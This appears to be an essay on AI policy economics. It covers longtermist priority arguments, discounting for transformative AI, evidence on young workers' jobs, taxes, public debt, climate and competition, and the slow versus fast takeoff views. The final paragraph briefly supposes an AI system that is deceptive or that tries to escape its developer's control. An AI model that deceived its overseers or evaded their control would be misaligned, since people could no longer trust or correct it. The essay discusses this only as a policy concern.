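A society may not have to settle whether to act on tiny probabilities when the stakes are enormous. A 1-in-100,000 reduction in the risk of catastrophe is small, but people wear helmets and seat belts against risks of one in a million. The problem is harder for individuals. If it takes $1 billion to reduce the risk by 1 in 100,000, a donor who gives $10,000 reduces it by one in ten billion. It would be reasonable for a government to act on the argument and for a donor to hesitate.

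The stakes also depend on whether possible people count morally. On some moral views, it isn't bad in itself if possible people never exist. Bostrom calculated that extinction would then deprive each living person of about 40 years of life on average. That would be terrible, but roughly comparable to world poverty or disease, and he concluded that reducing existential risk would be very important but "not completely dominating". Which problem people should work on would depend on what they were best placed to do. The stakes could become astronomical again if people now alive had even a small chance of living long enough to enjoy a galaxy settled by humans.

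A permanent dictatorship would still matter on many of these views, because a large population would exist either way and the dictator would make people's lives worse. Greaves and MacAskill therefore rely more on AI than on extinction to make their argument robust.

Their argument fails if people's welfare counts for less merely because it lies in the future. At a discount rate of 0.5% a year, a benefit 1,000 years from now counts for less than 1% of the same benefit today. A benefit that continued forever would count for no more than about 200 years of it would without discounting. Nearly all moral philosophers reject this kind of discounting, but economists are divided. In a survey that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38% of economists who specialise in discounting favoured a rate of zero.

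### Will AI wipe out other achievements?

In the fourth meaning of "secondary", work on other issues may be useless if AI is about to change everything. This argument doesn't depend on astronomical numbers, so it applies even for people who care only about the next few decades. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, examines three versions of it in *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless*: AI will solve the other problems, AI will kill everyone, or AI will change the world so unpredictably that people should save their resources and wait.

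One can estimate how much a policy loses with two rates. The discount rate, r, is how much less a benefit counts for each year of delay, and h is the yearly chance that AI erases the policy's benefits. A steady, permanent benefit keeps r ÷ (r + h) of its value. If r is 3% and h is 10%, it keeps 3/13, or 23%, and loses 77%. A benefit that lasts only two years loses just 9%, because AI will probably not arrive in time to erase it. With the same discount rate, other cases lose the following share of their value:

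| The benefit | 1.4% yearly chance | 10% yearly chance | 30% yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| lasts two years | 1% | 9% | 25% |
| lasts ten years | 6% | 35% | 66% |
| lasts forever | 32% | 77% | 91% |
| starts in ten years, then lasts forever | 41% | 92% | over 99% |

The wipe-out argument therefore counts heavily against slow reforms and hardly at all against urgent relief. A pension reform that takes ten years to begin would have to be about 12 times as valuable as otherwise required, while the value required of food aid this winter would hardly change. A high chance of transformative AI is even a reason to bring relief forward. In *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending*, Tristan Cook models how people who fund global health and animal welfare should speed up their spending if they expect AGI soon.

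Governments and charities already discount future benefits to allow for events that could prevent them. According to the UK government's *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, officials judge public projects using a basic discount rate of 3.5%, of which 1 percentage point is for catastrophic risk. GiveWell, which recommends charities, allows 1.4% a year for unforeseen events. A forum post, *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, argues that this allowance should cover transformative AI and that 1.4% is much too low. Rethink Priorities' *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* tentatively recommended keeping the figure because it was roughly in line with other estimates. Someone who expects transformative AI within ten years and thinks it would erase most benefits should use a much higher figure.

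Transformative AI would not necessarily erase the benefits of earlier work. If AI cures malaria in five years, malaria clinics will no longer be needed, but the children they save this year will still be alive. Only a catastrophe would cut those children's lives short. As Rethink Priorities points out, someone who puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 10% should still expect most health work to keep its value in the other 90% of cases.

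AI may also fail to solve problems that are mainly political. Scientists have developed excellent treatments for HIV, but political changes in the United States removed much of the money and organisation needed to deliver them. AI could invent cheap substitutes for meat, but farming companies could also use it to make factory farms more profitable. Human campaigns would still affect whether the substitutes or the factory farms won out.

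A field that stops work to wait for AI also loses its experts, who may be needed when AI arrives. AI policy can go out of date too, since a law written for today's models may not suit those of 2030. If unpredictable change were a good reason to stop work on health or farming, it would also be a good reason to stop much of the work on AI.

### Policies that matter more after the transition

For some policies the calculation gives the opposite result. A policy that brings a benefit of 1 a year forever is worth about 33.3 at a 3% discount rate. If transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, about 7.7 of that value comes from the years before it arrives and 25.6 from the years after. The policy would lose 77% of its value if AI erased the later benefits and gain 77% if AI doubled them.

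Institutions are the clearest candidates for issues that larger stakes would make more important. Rules about who commands the army, or who can remove a president, may matter far more if AI can replace soldiers and officials. Schmidt and Barrett (2023) argue in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* that the standard case for longtermism may be stronger for institutions than for individuals. The distribution of ownership could also become much more important if people no longer earned much from work.

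Some ordinary safety measures would become more valuable in the same way. Restrictions on buying the ingredients for biological weapons help only modestly as long as lack of knowledge is the main obstacle to making the weapons. If AI supplied that knowledge, controlling the ingredients would become one of the best remaining defences.

A policy's long-term value depends on whether its benefits survive, and a conqueror could abolish a defeated country's courts in a day. Suppose a country has a 50% chance of becoming the dominant power and would lose all its institutions if it didn't. An institution that mattered twice as much after victory would have the same expected value as if AI had never been invented. If it mattered ten times as much, because the winner's laws governed everyone, its expected value would be five times as high. The belief that the winner takes everything is therefore a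 poor reason to neglect how a likely winner is governed.

### Why a society should spread its effort

Even if AI is the largest problem and extra work on it does the most good today, it doesn't follow that everyone should work on it. The first people to join a neglected field can take the best opportunities, leaving less valuable ones for those who join later. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) shows how much this matters with an example in which a society divides its money between reducing existential risk and present consumption. In the example, doubling the spending on either one halves the value of an extra dollar spent there.

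They assume that the world now spends 0.001% of its income, or about $1 billion a year, on existential risk. They then compare an extra dollar spent on that risk with an extra dollar for people in extreme poverty. They work out the best share of world income for advantages of 10 and 10,000 times, and the same equations give the two cases between:

| How much more good an extra dollar does against existential risk today | Best share of world income to spend on it |
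|---|---|
| 10 times | about 0.25% |
| 100 times | 2.4% |
| 1,000 times | 20% |
| 10,000 times | 71% |

An extra dollar can do 1,000 times as much good on the neglected problem today, even though the best plan leaves 80% of income for everything else. The remaining 20% is 20,000 times what the world is assumed to spend on the problem now, and even the smallest share in the table is 250 times current spending. So people who say the world neglects existential risk can be right even if other issues matter too.

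How steeply the returns diminish is a guess. Existential risk also includes pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. Greaves and Tarsney also doubt that a society could devote nearly everything to the far future, because people would burn out or rebel. They think it more plausible that the best ways to reduce risk, beyond a modest amount of specialised work, would include good government, education and prosperity, which people want anyway.

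Rethink Priorities recommends a mixture of causes as a hedge against uncertainty about AI. That is sensible for a society that wants to avoid the worst mistakes, but uncertainty alone doesn't always favour a modest share. In the same example, a government that thought advantages of 10 times and 10,000 times equally likely would do best on average by spending about 56%, because the larger figure accounts for nearly all of the average. Diminishing returns are a stronger reason than uncertainty to spread effort across causes.

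People also have different skills. An experienced epidemiologist might do less good as a beginner in AI safety, and a housing ministry can't turn its planners into machine learning researchers. Work on other problems may help with AI too. Countries that learn to share warnings about new diseases, for example, will have people and procedures they could use in an AI emergency.

The argument for shifting more effort to AI is therefore strongest for donors who can support any cause, students choosing a career, and officials who divide money between departments, because they have a real choice. It also depends on how neglected the problem is. In 2020 Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation that focused on the risks of superintelligence, and it spent less than $30 million a year on them. Far more people now pay attention to AI, but some of them are trying to win the race, which may increase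 the risks. Greaves and MacAskill aren't sure that their conclusion would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best ways to help the far future, but they are confident that the world spends far too little today.

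## Which economic and policy questions would still matter

A government that works on several problems at once still has to decide which ordinary policies transformative AI would make more or less valuable. That depends partly on the takeoff. In a fast takeoff with one winner, a single country or company soon has most of the world's power and income. In a fast shared takeoff, many countries get similar AI within months of each other. In a slow takeoff, AI changes the economy over decades, as electricity did. The same four policies then raise different questions:

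| | Fast, one winner | Fast, shared | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and taxes | Can other countries tax the winner's profits? | What replaces wages, and the taxes on them, within a few years? | How do beginners get their first jobs? |
| Public debt | Can other countries afford the interest? | Will growth be higher than interest rates? | How much debt can ordinary growth support? |
| Climate | Who gets the winner's technology? | How quickly can countries build clean energy? | How quickly can emissions fall without a breakthrough? |
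| Competition and ownership | What can governments settle before anyone wins? | Who owns the machines? | Are companies abusing their market power? |

### What has happened to young workers

The most detailed evidence on jobs so far concerns young Americans. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP. They followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

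Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. If exposed jobs had grown like the rest, they would have employed 110 young people at the end for every 100 at the start. They employed 89, which is 19% fewer, and this is the headline gap that Brynjolfsson and his coauthors report. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer beginners rather than dismissing more, and the losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks.

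Brynjolfsson and his coauthors don't claim that AI caused all this, and education is the biggest reason for doubt. The gap between the most and least exposed groups is 18 percentage points before any adjustment. It falls to 15 after controlling for remote work alone, and to 9 after controlling for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees. Controlling for education, remote work and interest rates together leaves a gap of 8 points, which could be due to chance. But if AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect too. The two groups had also begun to diverge before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

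Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the effect in unemployment instead. They used the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official US unemployment rate, to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so they compared June to August 2026 with the four previous summers. They also compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees.

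Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026) reports no significant increase in unemployment among US university graduates. The rate in summer 2026 was 7.3%, within the range of earlier summers, which ran from 6.3% in 2022 to 7.8% in 2024. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking added nearly two points to the rate, but it still showed no significant rise in 2026.

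Both results can be right. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and becomes a shop manager doesn't appear in the exposed jobs in the payroll data, but isn't unemployed. In the ADP sample, total employment among 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed work made up for most of the losses. The household survey is also too small to detect modest changes in a narrow group, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out. Fairlie and Wu's result is good evidence against a surge in graduate unemployment, but weaker evidence that AI has had no effect on the jobs graduates get.

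Other studies disagree about the cause and about who has lost out. A US Census Bureau paper, *You're (not) Hired*, finds that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the most exposed combinations of state and industry over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) finds that the decline was among young workers without a degree, while the number of graduates in exposed occupations rose. The economist David Deming told OPB (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, and he suspects remote work is the cause. FOX 4's *Blame this, not AI, for rising unemployment among young college graduates* reports an estimate that remote work could account for 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment. However, remote work doesn't obviously explain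 why the losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

None of this shows which takeoff is coming, because fewer jobs for beginners would fit either a slow takeoff or the first years of a fast one. In a slow takeoff, the main problem would be that firms that stopped training beginners would later run short of experienced staff. Governments could respond by paying firms to take on apprentices. In a fast takeoff, an apprentice might finish training for a job that AI had already taken over, so income support would be safer.

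### Wages and the tax base

The jobs missing so far are too few to threaten government revenue. In the ADP data, falling employment in exposed occupations removed about 6% of young workers' jobs, and young workers are less than a tenth of the sample. That comes to under 0.6% of all jobs, before counting growth elsewhere.

A fast takeoff could do much more damage, because governments usually tax wages more heavily than income from property. Suppose half of a country's output goes to workers, who pay 30% of it in tax, and half goes to owners of capital, who pay 15%. Revenue is then 22.5% of output. If AI reduces the workers' share to a fifth, revenue changes as follows:

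| | Revenue as a share of output | Growth in output needed to keep revenue level |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 22.5% | none |
| Workers get a fifth, owners live in the country | 18% | 25% |
| Workers get a fifth, half the capital income goes to foreign owners whom the country can't tax | 12% | 88% |

If output doubled, a country whose citizens owned the machines would collect 60% more revenue. A country that rented its AI from a foreign winner would collect only about 7% more, and it would have to support many more people without wages. The first country could solve its problem by raising its tax on capital, to about 21% in this example. The second would need either the winner's cooperation or a tax on using AI inside its borders, and the winner could threaten to withdraw the service in response to such a tax.

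Tax reform is therefore one of the ordinary policies that matter more in a fast takeoff than in a slow one. If the workers' share fell from 50% to 45% over ten years, revenue in the same example would fall only from 22.5% to about 21.8% of output, and a government could adjust its tax rates gradually.

### Borrowing against future growth

People who expect AI to make their country very rich sometimes argue that it can safely borrow more now, since its debt will soon be small relative to its income. One reason for caution, given by the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish, is that expecting growth also raises interest rates. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, so borrowers have to offer them more. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save.

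A standard formula relates the two:

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, g is the expected growth of people's consumption, ρ is how impatient they are, and γ is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, a rise in growth from 2% to 10% raises the interest rate from 3% to 11%. If γ is 2 instead, the rate goes from 5% to 21%, which is twice the increase in growth. The formula leaves out risk, and governments have often borrowed at rates below growth, so the exact figures mean little. But the formula still gives a good reason not to assume that growth would rise this much without interest rates rising too.

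Timing makes the problem worse, because interest rates can rise as soon as lenders expect growth, and tax revenue rises only when the growth arrives. Suppose a country's debt equals a year's output, it has to refinance all of it every year, and its budget balances apart from interest. For five years lenders expect a boom and charge 6%, while the economy grows by 3%. The debt rises to 115% of output. Five years later it depends on what AI did:

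| What happens in the next five years | Growth | Interest rate | Debt at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A boom, with interest rates below growth | 15% | 10% | 92% |
| A boom, with interest rates above growth | 15% | 20% | 143% |
| A boom mostly in other countries | 5% | 10% | 146% |
| No boom | 3% | 3% | 115% |

The country that misses the boom does worst, because its lenders can invest in the winner's data centres instead and will want a similar return from any other borrower. The possibility that one country will win everything is therefore a reason for most governments to borrow less.

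A government that is confident of fast growth would do better to fix its interest rate for decades. If it borrowed at a fixed 2% and the economy grew 10% a year, debt equal to a year's output would fall to 69% of output in five years. But this works only if lenders expect less growth than the government does. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made their argument in 2023, they took low long-term interest rates as a sign that markets didn't expect transformative AI soon. Governments could in principle have profited from extra borrowing if the markets were wrong, but otherwise they would have had more debt without the extra growth to help pay for it.

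### Betting the climate on AI

Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, made a similar bet on climate at a conference in Washington in October 2024. He said the world would miss its climate targets anyway, because it wasn't organised to meet them, and that he would rather bet on AI to solve the problem than hold AI back to save energy.

Schmidt may be right that holding back AI would do little to reduce emissions. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and although their share is growing, nearly all emissions come from other sources. But this also means governments can cut most emissions without restricting AI. Schmidt's argument supports building data centres, preferably with clean power, but it doesn't justify delaying emissions cuts in steel, heating or transport.

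Delaying emissions cuts in the hope that AI will help would be harmful if AI achieved less than expected. People release roughly 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so starting the same programme of cuts ten years later would add about 400 billion tonnes. By the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's central estimate, that would cause nearly 0.2°C of extra warming, which would last for centuries unless somebody removed the carbon dioxide.

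A country that waits saves the cost of the cuts if AI makes them unnecessary, but pays for extra damage and a more hurried programme if AI doesn't. If waiting would save $100 billion in the first case and cost an extra $200 billion in the second, then waiting makes sense only if AI has more than a two-thirds chance of solving the problem in time. Both amounts are invented, and anyone who favours waiting should give their own estimates.

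Even in a fast takeoff, AI might not solve climate change in time. It might design a much cheaper way to remove carbon dioxide in a week, but people or robots would still have to build the plants and find the energy to run them. A very fast industrial expansion could also burn a lot of fossil fuel first. And if one country controlled the technology, poorer countries would have to hope it would share. Since most benefits of climate policy come decades later, the wipe-out argument is a fair reason to favour measures that bring benefits soon, such as replacing coal plants that also pollute the air, or building sea walls in places that already flood.

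### Competition and ownership

Questions about taxes, debt and climate all depend on who owns the AI. If competition made AI companies pass most of the gains on to customers, a competition authority could treat them much like any other companies. If a few owners kept most of the gains, whether people had any income once wages had fallen would depend on what they owned.

Whether the first developer wins everything would also affect what governments could still do. A competition authority can break up a company only if the company obeys the courts, and a company or government with a decisive strategic advantage might not. So someone who believes that the winner takes everything has more reason than most to treat mergers and exclusive access to chips as pressing issues now, before there is a winner, rather than as secondary ones.

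But more competition isn't always safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, close rivals take fewer safety precautions. Companies that agreed to slow down together could break competition law. A sensible policy might stop AI companies from buying each other while explicitly allowing them to agree on safety tests and pauses. The competition authority would then have to make sure the companies didn't use safety meetings to fix prices.

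Governments could also spread ownership by buying shares. At a valuation of $2 trillion, 1% of Anthropic costs $20 billion. If the company later made $1 trillion a year in profit, the government's share would be $10 billion a year, but if it failed, the government would lose its $20 billion. Since nobody knows which developer will win, or whether the suppliers will keep the profits, a public fund would do better to own small stakes in companies across the whole economy. Norway's fund already owns about 1.5% of the shares in the world's listed companies.

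Owning shares in foreign companies is a better hedge for a small country such as Norway than planning to tax those companies later, because the country gets its claim before anyone knows who has won. But the claim holds only while the winner respects foreigners' property. It probably would in a shared or slow takeoff, but if it took over the world, the shares might be worth nothing.

### Two views of what to do now

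People who disagree completely about takeoff can still support many of the same policies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published the best-known case for the slow view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, turning them into products, and the much slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Because that last step is so slow, they expect the largest economic effects to take decades.

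Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend that governments build resilience instead of planning around controlling a superintelligence. Resilience means making society better at limiting and repairing damage, whatever its source. If criminals use AI to write convincing fraudulent emails, for example, better email filters and fraud checks by banks protect people whichever model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor are especially wary of letting only a few trusted companies control powerful AI, because this would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those companies' defences.

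In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a far more dramatic forecast, that a century of technological progress in under ten years is likely. They estimate that the computing power for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year and that AI uses it about ten times as efficiently each year. The amount of research AI could do therefore grows 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. If AI and people did equal amounts of research one year, their combined research would be 13 times as large the next. The forecast allows for diminishing returns and slow experiments, which would hold discoveries back.

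"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" describes the last century as if it had happened ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Technology would speed up tenfold, but people would still think, sleep and hold elections at the old pace. The tenfold estimate could easily be too high, since it extends trends from early 2025 far into the future, but governments would struggle even with a threefold speed-up.

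MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the "all or nothing" view that only alignment matters because an aligned superintelligence could handle everything else. Some dangers, such as new weapons, could arrive before an AI that is able and trusted to deal with them. Laws and institutions take years to build. Countries may also find it easier to agree to share power while none knows who will win. Two equally matched countries could both prefer a guaranteed half to an even chance of everything or nothing, but once one has won, it has little reason to share.

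MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore recommend, among other things, spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, keeping frontier AI available to many parties, and removing rules that make it needlessly hard for government agencies to use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor could support most of this for their own reasons. They too want many people to have access to AI, public agencies to know how to use it, and better information about what AI is doing, through measures such as compulsory reports of serious failures and protection for whistleblowers.

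The two sides disagree most clearly about policies that are expensive or restrictive. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear new weapons of mass destruction, which is a reason to restrict public access to some AI systems, while Narayanan and Kapoor think such restrictions do more harm than good. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want to start on laws for digital minds and for property in space, which would be a strange priority if AI were going to spread as slowly as electricity did. They also think governments have much less time to fix mistakes. On the slow view, a government can correct a poor law a few years after passing it, but on theirs, a decade's worth of change might happen before the correction.

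Events since 2025 support parts of both views. AI does a growing share of the research at Anthropic, but most executives still report that it has had no effect on their firms. A government that can't tell which view is right can at least start with the measures that make sense under both, most of which are cheap.

### Does fear of catastrophe crowd out other concerns?

Some critics think that talk of distant catastrophe makes people neglect the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

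Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Participants in three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later experiments also how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

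The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read them also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. People in every group of the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

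In the second experiment, however, the catastrophe headlines lowered people's rating of how much immediate harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The third and largest experiment found no such drop, so the second result was probably chance, though a small effect is still possible.

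The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the critics' claim, that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias. But a parliament has limited time and has to choose among issues that a survey participant can worry about all at once. If a committee spends six of its ten days of AI hearings on superintelligence, it has four left for everything else, even if its members are as worried about bias as before. Hoes and Gilardi measured ratings, and in some experiments support for petitions and policies, but not budgets or lawmakers' time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the effect on funding and regulators' attention as an open question. Researchers could start to answer it by counting hearings and grants before and after events such as the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park.

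The headlines were also about catastrophe, not a race. A politician who fears extinction may well want more regulation of AI, including rules that reduce immediate harms, while one who thinks the winner takes everything may want less regulation of any kind, as Trump did at Doonbeg. So belief in a decisive race could crowd out other concerns even if fear of extinction doesn't, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments didn't test whether it does.

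Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging Near- and Long-Term Concerns about AI* (2019) that separating the two sets of concerns does harm because the problems are connected. Methods for understanding why an AI refused someone a loan may later help researchers check whether a more powerful system is deceptive. The rules and habits that governments adopt for today's AI will shape how they treat its successors, for better or worse. A regulator that has spent five years investigating biased hiring software will have staff who know how to demand a company's records. It could later need them to investigate a system that tried to escape its developer's control.
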